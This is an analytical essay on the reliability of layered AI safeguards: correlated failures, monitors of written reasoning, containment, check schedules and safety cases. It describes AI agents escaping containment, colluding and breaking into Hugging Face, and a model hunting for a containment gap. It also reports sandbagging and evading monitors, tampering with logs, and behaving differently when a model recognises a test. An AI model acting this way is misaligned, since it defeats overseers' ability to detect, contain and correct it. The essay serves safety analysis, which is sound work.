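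Suppose 100 people a year want to misuse a model. Fifty would spend $58 to do it, and two of those 50 would spend $14,000. Raising the cost of misuse from $58 to $14,000 then cuts successes from 50 a year to two. How much the public benefits depends on what the other 48 people do. If they can misuse an equally capable model for $58, most of the harm moves there, just as hijackers could avoid the few aircraft that have barriers. A developer that considers only its own liability would still count the full reduction as a benefit.

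### Monitors, containment and reviewers

There is less evidence on the other layers. The UK AI Security Institute used an automated monitor to search more than 2,700 records of its past tests for models that reasoned about doing badly on purpose, and found none. If the monitor caught every case, the true rate is below about 0.11%, with 95% confidence. If it caught only half, that limit doubles to about 0.22%.

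The institute had reason to doubt that its monitor caught everything. In trials where researchers told small models to underperform, monitors that read the models' output became less accurate as the tasks got harder, while probes of the models' internal activity stayed fairly accurate. With a larger model and a more complex task, both methods became less accurate. Some demands may therefore be hard for both methods, and shared difficulty of this kind made independently written programs fail together.

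How often containment is needed depends on the model inside it. The UK AI Security Institute reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models. If the same were true in real use, containment would be needed more often with the newer model. The result doesn't show how often containment fails.

Human review costs the most per case. Suppose a developer handles a million exchanges a day and a reviewer needs five minutes for each case. Reviewing the 0.05% that the newest classifiers refuse would take 42 hours of work a day, or about five people working eight-hour shifts. Reviewing the 5.5% that the probe escalates would take more than 570 people. Reviewers can therefore back up the cheaper layers only on the few cases those layers select, and they don't see the cases those layers miss.

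### What overlap does to the price

Suppose a developer has a safeguard that misses 2% of attacks and adds a second that also misses 2%. If they fail independently, both miss 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.04%. If a fifth of each layer's failures also defeat the other, which is a beta factor of 0.2, the chance that both miss is

0.2 × 0.02 + (0.8 × 0.02)² = 0.0043, or about 0.43%.

That is more than ten times the independent figure. The next table prices the layers for a developer that faces one serious attack a year and would lose $1 billion if the attack succeeded.

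| Purchase | Yearly worth if independent | Yearly worth if a fifth of failures are shared |
|---|---|---|
| Second layer | $19.6 million | $15.7 million |
| Third layer | $392,000 | $252,000 |
| Halving the shared fraction for two layers | – | $1.9 million |

The second layer still has most of its original value. But with two layers in place, halving their overlap is worth almost eight times as much as adding a third layer of the same kind.

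The one-fifth figure is an assumption. A developer can measure the overlap by running the same attacks against each layer separately and counting the attacks that both layers miss. With 10,000 attacks, the number in Anthropic's first automated test, that count should be about four if the layers are independent and 43 if a fifth of failures are shared. With 500 attacks, the expected counts are 0.2 and 2.1, which are too small to distinguish reliably. Even the larger test would measure overlap only for the kinds of attack it includes.

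Cunningham and colleagues made a related comparison on about 7,000 exchanges from human testers. The probe's scores were less like a classifier's than the scores of two classifiers of different sizes were like each other. Combining the probe with a classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers, even though the probe takes far less computation. For one open model, a probe uses about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token (a piece of text), while even a small separate classifier uses about 8 billion.

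The cheaper backup was also the better one because it worked by a different method. The combinations' scores are probably slightly too high, since the researchers chose each pair's weights on the same data they used to score it, but equal weights did almost as well for the probe and classifier. The probe and classifier also learned from the same kind of training data, so both could miss a danger that the written rules leave out.

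### Dung and Mai's comparison of training methods

Dung and Mai ask the same question about alignment techniques, which are methods for making AI systems behave as people intend. They start with ten techniques that each fail with probability 0.1. The chance that all ten fail together is 1 in 10 billion if the failures are independent and 1 in 10 if they are perfectly correlated.

Dung and Mai then compare seven techniques under seven conditions. They call a condition a failure mode if it gives a technique a non-negligible chance of failing. The conditions are:

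- **Cost:** developers are unwilling or unable to pay for the technique, in money or lost performance.
- **Jump:** AI abilities become extreme or advance in sudden leaps.
- **Deception:** models learn early in training to pretend to be aligned.
- **Collusion:** AI systems work together against the people overseeing them.
- **Spread:** training on one narrow kind of bad behavior makes a model behave badly in general.
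- **Checking:** judging a piece of work is not much easier than doing it.
- **Generalization:** good behavior in training turns into dangerous behavior elsewhere.

In their table, reproduced here with shorter labels, "x" marks a failure mode and "?" an unclear case.

| Technique | Cost | Jump | Deception | Collusion | Spread | Checking | Generalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | – | x | x | – | x | x | x |
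| AI feedback | – | x | x | x | x | x | x |
| Weak-to-strong training | – | x | x | x | x | x | x |
| Debate | ? | x | – | x | x | x | x |
| Representation engineering | – | – | x | – | – | – | x |
| Scientist AI | x | ? | – | ? | – | – | – |
| Iterated amplification | x | – | – | – | – | – | x |

In the first two techniques, people or another AI system rate the model's answers. Weak-to-strong training uses a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model. In debate, two systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. Representation engineering finds and adjusts patterns inside the model that correspond to concepts such as honesty. Scientist AI is a proposed system that explains and predicts but doesn't pursue goals. In iterated amplification, a person splits hard tasks into easier ones for weaker AI systems, and the combined results train a stronger one.

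The three techniques that are cheapest and easiest to adopt share five failure modes, so a developer who uses all three gets much less redundancy than three independent techniques would provide. Debate and representation engineering share only one failure mode, dangerous generalization, so Dung and Mai recommend more research on combining them. They also favor work on Scientist AI, which has the fewest definite failure modes but may perform worse than ordinary models, so companies have little reason to build it.

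The comparison can't supply a beta factor because Dung and Mai don't estimate how likely the conditions are. A mark in the table may stand for a 1% chance of failure or a 90% chance, so two techniques that share one very likely condition could overlap more than two that share five unlikely ones. The marks are also judgments, and the table is sometimes inconsistent with the discussion. For instance, Dung and Mai write in the discussion that systems trained by iterated amplification may be prone to deception and collusion, but the table lists neither as a problem for the technique. They call the analysis exploratory.

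It also covers only methods that shape the model itself, which leaves out four of the five layers in a deployed system. Dung and Mai expect measures in those other layers to be promising additions because they work differently. For example, a model that deceives its trainers could pass refusal training and still be unable to reach the network because the cable is unplugged.

### Errors that language models share

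Developers increasingly use one language model to check another, so it matters whether models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models on two public leaderboards and a résumé-screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models picking at random among three wrong choices would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture made more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models made similar errors even when they came from different companies.

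The 60% applies only to cases where both models have failed, so it is not a beta factor. It still suggests that a majority vote among models will sometimes confirm a mistake.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) reviews similar evidence from software. In one analysis of about 331,000 programs written by nine models, at least 62% had security flaws, and the models made broadly the same coding errors. Ghanem also cites two 2026 studies that repeated the Knight–Leveson experiment with AI coding agents and again found many shared failures, as well as work by Goel and colleagues, who found that models' errors are becoming more alike as their abilities increase.

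A buyer who wants to know whether a checker is independent of a particular model can use Ghanem's ratio:

ρ = checker's miss rate on that model's own flaws ÷ checker's miss rate on flaws from elsewhere.

A ratio of one indicates independence. Suppose a checker misses 10% of the flaws engineers planted but 30% of those the model produced. The ratio is three, so multiplying the model's flaw rate by 10% would give only a third of the true rate of escaped flaws.

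Buying the checker from another company may not bring the ratio down to one, because companies train their models on much of the same public text and code. Ghanem expects more from tools that work differently, such as programs that test code against fixed rules, although these help only with the kinds of flaw they cover. A human checker who reads the machine's verdict before forming an opinion may also repeat its mistake. Ghanem's broader claim, that models fail together when they write, defend and attack the same software, is still a hypothesis.

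### Shared testers and released models

Layers can also depend on the same outside organization. The UK AI Security Institute has studied more than 30 advanced systems and tests safeguards for several leading developers. If its testers overlook a kind of attack, all of those developers may underestimate p. This is a shared unknown rate, because the mistake affects estimates of p rather than causing safeguards to fail. A second tester using different methods would reduce this shared uncertainty.

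A tester can also be a common cause of real harm if its containment fails. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute disclosed that AI agents in a routine cyber test had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organizations. It later examined why Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, had pursued an unsanctioned attack, and it tightened the security of its test systems. One incident isn't enough to estimate how often this happens. But developers that send their models to an outside tester rely on its containment, and a weakness there could affect models from every company that uses that tester.

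Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that define it, so anyone can run a copy. This can disable several safeguards at once, because the developer no longer controls the classifiers and monitors around the model and can't fix weaknesses in copies other people hold. For such a model, a safeguard inside the weights is worth more than another one outside them. In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported on one such safeguard, removing dangerous material from the training data of open biological models. It found the method effective and selective, but not necessarily durable if someone trains the model further.

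### Jones's model of spending on AI risk

The economist Charles Jones asks how much a country should pay for protection in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). He begins with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States in effect gave up about 4% of its yearly output to reduce a roughly 0.3% risk of death. Many experts think the risk from advanced AI is at least that large.

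Jones then uses the value of a statistical life, which economists derive from what people pay to avoid small risks of death. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's output per person in the United States. He finds that if the danger is spread over two decades, spending 5% of output a year could be justified, depending on how well the spending works. In most of the scenarios and parameter combinations in his formal model, the best choice is spending at least 1% of output a year, even if people care nothing about future generations.

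The condition about how well the spending works is crucial. The table gives a simplified break-even price as a percentage of yearly output over 20 years. It assumes a value of $10 million per life and output of $86,000 per person, and ignores growth and discounting.

| Risk of death without spending | Spending removes all of it | Half | A tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.3% | 0.06% |
| 1% | 5.8% | 2.9% | 0.6% |
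| 5% | 29% | 15% | 2.9% |

The best amount to spend is usually lower than these figures because later programs have less risk left to remove. Suppose the risk is 1% and each program costs 1% of output a year. If every program halves the remaining risk, the first is worth 2.9% of output a year, the second 1.5% and the third 0.7%, so the country should buy two. If the second overlaps with the first and removes only a fifth of the remaining risk, it is worth 0.6%, so the country should buy one.

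One objection to this approach is that the value of a statistical life is estimated from small risks to individuals, such as those in dangerous jobs, and may not apply to a risk that threatens everyone at once. It could be too low, because it leaves out people not yet born, or too high for large risks, because people can't pay more than they have. Jones's result without future generations addresses only the first of these concerns.

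A more serious problem is that nobody has measured how much catastrophic risk a dollar of safety spending removes. The classifier tests measure how well classifiers stop known kinds of attack, and even there cost is a poor guide to protection. Cunningham and colleagues cut the computing cost by more than 95% between their first and last designs, yet testers found fewer vulnerabilities per attempt. Setting a budget as a percentage of national output therefore doesn't settle which safeguards a government should buy. Funding research into cheaper and less similar layers could remove more risk than spending the same sum on running more copies of the existing ones.

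## AI safeguards whose failures change over time

We priced a second layer of AI protection by assuming that a layer that misses 2% of attacks this month will still miss 2% next year. A valve usually corrodes slowly, and engineers can measure the corrosion, but an AI safeguard can lose most of its value in a day even if the safeguard itself doesn't change.

A safeguard's failure rate in use can differ from the rate measured before release for four main reasons. The developer may put a new model behind an old safeguard, people may use the model for new kinds of work, and attackers may learn what gets through. These three changes make the measured rate go out of date. The model may also behave differently when it detects a test, in which case the measured rate may be wrong from the start, because the tests are not a fair sample of the model's behavior in use.

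### A new model behind an old safeguard

A monitor's failure probability, p, depends on the model it watches. A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, can catch a plan only if the model writes the plan down. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. The model's safety documentation reports a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors can detect misbehavior from its reasoning, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Astra was harder to monitor than an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most output lengths.

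OpenAI tested Astra both without doing anything to change what it revealed and while pushing it to evade the monitors, according to documentation quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that under pressure Astra could deliberately underperform on tests without being caught, and could sometimes get past the company's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. Astra was also better at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning, with Forkast, a trade news site, giving scores of 16.1% for Sol and 60.9% for Astra. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides messages in ordinary-looking text, which suggests it may evade monitors mainly on tasks that need little reasoning.

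The evidence of evasion comes largely from tests in which researchers told the model to evade. OpenAI also found that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it drew about half as many flags for serious misbehavior. A buyer needs to combine the two findings:

undetected misbehavior = how often the model misbehaves × chance that the monitor misses it.

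If misbehavior halves but the monitor's miss rate rises from 2% to 10%, undetected misbehavior becomes 2.5 times as common. Flag counts may also be misleading if the flags depend on what the model writes. A monitor that caught 80% of Sol's misbehavior and 40% of Astra's would raise half as many flags for Astra even if both models misbehaved equally often.

Forkast links the change to Astra's design, which repeatedly passes information through the same part of the model. Several experts told Fortune (2026) that they worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent. If other companies copy and extend the design, monitors that rely on written reasoning could weaken across the industry at about the same time, which would be a common-cause failure.

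A newer model may also attempt more harmful actions that its safeguards have to stop. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, less than a month after releasing its predecessor. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi quotes a Wall Street Journal interview in which OpenAI's head of safety systems said the new version was more deceptive and more inclined to go ahead without permission. A safeguard with the same p would therefore have let more harm through.

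### New uses and opponents who learn

A safeguard that is adequate for short tasks can fail on longer ones. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a model that could work alone for very long periods. In one trial, researchers told it to post its results only to an internal chat. The model instead followed a public benchmark's instructions to post them on a public website. To do so, it spent an hour finding a gap in its containment, where earlier models had given up.

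A model that makes more attempts to escape is more likely to succeed, even if the containment is no weaker. Suppose the containment has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on each attempt. A model that tries once gets out 0.1% of the time, while one that tries 500 times gets out 39% of the time. A test with short tasks would measure a rate close to 0.1%.

OpenAI paused access to the model, turned the failures into new tests, and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can interrupt it. When researchers replayed a small set of the sessions in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehavior, and everything they missed was low severity. OpenAI then restored limited access and saw no serious evasion over the next several weeks. These results are good evidence that the safeguards work against those failures, but much weaker evidence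 about failures nobody has seen yet.

Human attackers also change the demands by sharing jailbreaks, so requests that work become more common over time. OpenAI retests new models against jailbreaks from earlier rounds and also runs new automated attacks. Retesting old jailbreaks can only show whether known holes are still closed. Estimating p against people who have kept learning requires new attacks, and the estimate is likely to be too low if the testers learn more slowly than the attackers.

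### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools, could exploit security flaws. It had switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability and relied on containment to keep the agents away from the internet and from each other. The agents got past both restrictions and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

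METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated the attack with a researcher from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to cheat. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. These were 22% of the tasks but 93% of those that the agents discussed with each other.

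The agents' failures were far from independent. Once one agent found a gap, the others could read about it, so a failure rate measured on isolated agents would have been much too low. The restrictions on communication between agents and on internet access also shared a weakness, because all the agents could reach the same software service, and flaws in it let them bypass both. This was a common-cause failure of two safeguards that might have looked separate.

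OpenAI's technical report shows that the company had several warnings.

| Date in 2026 | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet | The leaders who handled the July alert did not grasp its significance |
| June 27 | A security tool detected unusual activity in the research network | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
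| July 5 | An alert followed the failure of the shared service | Staff closed the known gaps, and testing resumed on July 7 |
| July 16 | Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion | OpenAI contacted it the next day, as a customer |
| July 19 | An alert showed unusual use of credentials | OpenAI stopped the tests and linked the two events on July 20 |

About eight weeks passed between the first observation and containment. The agents found another gap on July 8, the day after testing resumed, and the main intrusion took place from July 11 to July 13. A better detector alone would not have been enough, because people had already seen part of the problem and let the work continue.

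OpenAI's monitors of written reasoning were not running on these tests. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports OpenAI's claim that its current system would have alerted staff in time to act on the break-in. In a replay, the alert came about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI had improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident, so the replay probably overstates how well they would detect something new. METR did not check OpenAI's claim, which was outside the scope of its investigation.

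A September incident is a fairer test, though only one case, because it was a real event that the monitor's designers had not seen in advance. A model in training used a configuration error to reach the internet. The monitor flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI now also expects staff to pause the activity after the most serious alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

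For METR's account, three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and worked from about 1,300 transcripts, which were so long that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, though METR says it mentioned every important redaction. The counts of 1,200 and 700 are therefore good enough to show the scale of the cooperation, but not to estimate a precise failure rate.

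### Models that recognize a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. It matters for p because a model that recognizes a test may behave better or worse than usual.

The July agents knew that a scorer would judge them. Some read the published description of the test and concluded that a correct answer would count only if they had obtained it in the intended way. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, but the mistaken belief changed the agents' behavior. Many already had the correct answer and kept attacking Hugging Face for days, partly to learn about the nonexistent check.

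Some agents also tried to disguise what they had done. METR found that they had succeeded in parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, always on a small scale. OpenAI says that it observed attempts to manipulate records of tool use, but that none affected the logs shown to its graders and monitors. The two statements may refer to different records. But if agents can alter the records a developer uses to count failures, the measured failure rate will be too low.

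If a model recognizes when it is being tested, its test results could greatly understate how often it fails. Suppose a model completes 3,000 tests without a harmful action. This normally gives 95% confidence that it takes such an action in fewer than 0.1% of cases. But if the model recognizes nine tests in ten and always behaves well in those, only 300 tests are informative, and the limit rises to 1%. More tests of the same kind would lower the calculated limit, but it would still be ten times too low.

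Tests can also overstate the danger. In preliminary experiments after the July incident, OpenAI found that its models were over a hundred times less likely to attack systems outside their task when they ran with the instructions and software that customers get. A test without the usual safeguards therefore greatly overstated the danger in ordinary use, though it was realistic about the danger in OpenAI's own laboratory, where the harm began.

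Developers can check whether a model recognizes a test by looking in its written reasoning for statements that it seems to be in one. This gets harder if newer models control their written reasoning better, as Astra does. A fall in monitorability therefore weakens both the monitor and one way to check whether the monitor's test results are valid.

### How often to check

Periodic checks can limit how long a weakened safeguard stays in use. Engineers estimate that a hidden fault in a valve lasts, on average, half the interval between checks. Unlike a valve with such a fault, a weakened AI safeguard still works some of the time.

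Suppose a safeguard misses 2% of attacks. Each month there is a 5% chance of a change that raises the miss rate to 50%, and every check finds the change and repairs the safeguard fully. These numbers are illustrative. The average miss rate is

2% + 48% × share of time that the safeguard is weakened.

If changes arrive at random at a rate of h per month and checks are T months apart, that share is

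1 − (1 − e^(−hT)) / (hT).

When hT is small, this is close to hT/2, the engineers' rule. With h at 0.05 and checks every six months, the rule gives 15%. The full formula gives 13.6%, which is lower because a safeguard that is already weakened can't be weakened again. The average miss rate is then 8.5%, more than four times the rate measured before release. The table treats monthly chances of 1, 5 and 20% as rates of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.2 changes a month.

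| Monthly chance of a change | Checks every month | Every 3 months | Every 6 months | Every 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.2% | 2.7% | 3.4% | 4.8% |
| 5% | 3.2% | 5.4% | 8.5% | 13.9% |
| 20% | 6.5% | 13.9% | 22.0% | 31.8% |

Annual checks may be good enough if changes are rare, but if changes are common, even monthly checks leave a miss rate more than three times the original.

The developer in the earlier example, who faces one serious attack a year and would lose $1 billion if it succeeded, could also spend the money on a second layer. The second layer has the same miss rates as the first, and the developer checks both every six months. If changes affect each layer separately, they are rarely weak at the same time. If a single change, such as a new model, weakens both, they miss 25% of attacks until the next check. The table assumes that the layers' misses are otherwise independent,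 which favors the second layer.

| Monthly chance of a change | Yearly worth of checking monthly instead of every 6 months | Yearly worth of a second layer, separate changes | Yearly worth of a second layer, shared changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $11.7 million | $32.9 million | $26.4 million |
| 5% | $53.5 million | $76.7 million | $50.9 million |
| 20% | $155.5 million | $162.7 million | $115.8 million |

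The choice then depends on prices. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that safety monitoring adds 20% to computing during development. A layer with that overhead would cost $20 million a year for a developer that spends $100 million a year on computing. Ten extra checks a year would cost the same if each cost $2 million.

At these prices and a 1% monthly chance, the second layer pays for itself and the extra checks do not. If changes are shared, the two are nearly equal at 5%, and the checks are worth about $40 million more than the second layer at 20%. If changes are separate, the second layer is always the better first purchase. Whether to buy both also depends on whether changes are shared. At a 5% monthly chance, monthly checks are still worth $27.8 million after the developer adds a second layer if changes are shared, but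 only $7.5 million if they are separate.

### Checks that miss a change

Real checks do not find every change. If the chance of a change is 5% a month and each check has a 50% chance of finding one, the average miss rate is 17.1% with six-monthly checks and 5.4% with monthly checks. With perfect checks, the rates would be 8.5% and 3.2%. Frequent checks help more when checks are imperfect, because the next check may find a change that the last one missed.

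More frequent checks don't help with changes that the check can never find, such as one that appears only when the model detects that it is not being tested. Suppose the check can't find one change in ten. These changes accumulate, and after two years there is an 11% chance that at least one has happened. By then, the average miss rate with monthly checks is about 8.4%, nearly the same as with six-monthly checks that find every change. Finding the undetected changes requires a different kind of check, just as the gas detector with blocked ports needed a test through its main ports.

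Repairs can fail too. On July 5 and 6 OpenAI closed the gaps it knew about, but the agents soon found another in the same service. If repairs work only half the time and a failed repair leaves the fault in place until the next check, the average miss rates are the same 17.1% and 5.4%. Slow repairs also leave a safeguard weak for longer. If checks are monthly and repairs take another month, the average miss rate is about 5.3%.

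### Changes that come at bad times

The formula assumes that changes arrive at random, but a developer knows when it will release a new model. Suppose new models are the only cause of change, one arrives every six months, and each has a 26% chance of weakening the safeguard, the same six-month chance as before. A developer that checks the safeguard with the old model just before each release leaves any fault in place for nearly the whole period and has an average miss rate of 14.4%. If it instead checks the safeguard with each new model just before putting that model into use, the rate stays at about 2%. Two such checks a year are therefore better than twelve on fixed dates, which would leave an average miss rate of about 3%.

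Attacks may also be more frequent while the safeguard is weak, for example if people share jailbreaks when they find them. Suppose the developer normally faces one attack a year, but attacks come at a rate of five a year while the safeguard is weak. With six-monthly checks and a 5% monthly chance of a change, the expected loss rises from $85 million to $357 million a year. Monthly checks would reduce it to $81 million, so they would be worth $276 million a year instead of $53.5 million.

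Even monthly checks are too infrequent for agents that work at machine speed. In July, the break-in began only about three days after the agents gained a new route to the internet. A monitor that runs all the time in effect checks every few minutes, but someone still has to check that the monitor is working.

### The objection of false precision

A critic can object that nobody knows the monthly chance of a change or how bad the change would be. The results in the table range from 2.2% to 31.8%, depending mostly on an invented input, so reporting 8.5% suggests that the developer knows more than it does. The caveats can also get lost as the number passes from an analyst to a manager and then into a public document. A developer that wants to release a model can choose inputs that give a reassuring answer.

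There is some evidence about the rate, but it mostly supports the critic. OpenAI has described at least seven gaps in its containment that models exploited between May and September 2026, with at least four in July and at least one each in May, June and September. If gaps appeared at random, seven in five months would be consistent with a rate of about 0.6 to 2.9 a month, at 95% confidence. But at least four of the seven were in the same service, and agents chained some of them together, so they were not independent. The count also depends on what qualifies as a separate gap. It covers a great many training and test runs, and starting it in a month with a known failure makes the rate look higher. It is therefore hard to estimate one particular safeguard's monthly chance of failure from these events.

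The developer has to choose a schedule anyway, and any schedule implies an assumption about how often changes happen. At $2 million per check, monthly checks are worth their extra cost in the example if changes come more often than about once every five years. A developer that declines monthly checks is acting as if changes are rarer than that. Writing this assumption down allows an engineer who has seen two such changes in the past year to challenge it.

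I find no such defense for quoting one cell of the table as the safeguard's actual miss rate.

The reply supports using the table to compare schedules, where only large differences matter. A developer that publishes a figure should also give its range and the assumed rate of change.

### Safety cases and new estimates

A safety case is one place to record such assumptions. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Nuclear plant operators have long written safety cases, including one for Sizewell B. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that AI developers use them to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

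OpenAI went further on September 28, 2026, arguing in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks, and OpenAI's agents had learned some of their habits of cheating during it. Ideally the documentation would amount to a full safety case, but OpenAI calls this an aspiration and says such cases are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings new complexity.

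The guidelines address several causes of change. As The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports, developers should track whether models recognize tests, and set thresholds that block further work. They should attack their own containment with versions of the model still in training, to test the old safeguard against the new model. Automated graders should not see a model's reasoning, since rewarding harmless-looking reasoning could teach the model to hide its plans. Developers should also store records where agents can't alter them, and use a monitor that can pause a run automatically.

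The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so they don't address attackers who learn after release or customers who find new uses. OpenAI's November statement, *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), partly fills this gap. The company says it has introduced safety cases and now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before public release. It also tests containment continuously. But OpenAI still judges its own safety cases, with review by an internal advisory group and oversight by a committee of its foundation's board, whereas at Sizewell B an outside regulator had to accept the argument. The blogger thezvi thinks the September proposal would be a great improvement if OpenAI fully implemented it, but isn't sure it would be enough.

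A safety case for the illustrative safeguard should claim an average miss rate that includes the time between checks, such as 8.5%, instead of the 2% measured before release. It should also list the events that would invalidate the estimate. The 2026 incidents suggest several: a new model or stage of training, access to new tools, much longer tasks, a newly shared jailbreak, a fall in monitorability, and an alert that staff can't explain. OpenAI has acted on some of these. In August 2026, after deciding that Astra might have critical hacking abilities, OpenAI required its strictest security for work on the model and kept many workloads paused until they met the new standard.

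The developer can also set a numerical trigger by working out what miss rate would change its decision. If a second layer costs $40 million a year and reliably stops 98% of what the first one misses, it pays for itself once the first layer's miss rate passes about 4.1%. Distinguishing a 4% miss rate from a 2% one takes about 760 test attacks, with a 5% chance of error either way. Detecting a jump from 2% to 50% takes only ten attacks, with an error rate below 2%, provided the attacks include the kind that now gets through. The developer can therefore test for large changes every day and for small ones every few months.
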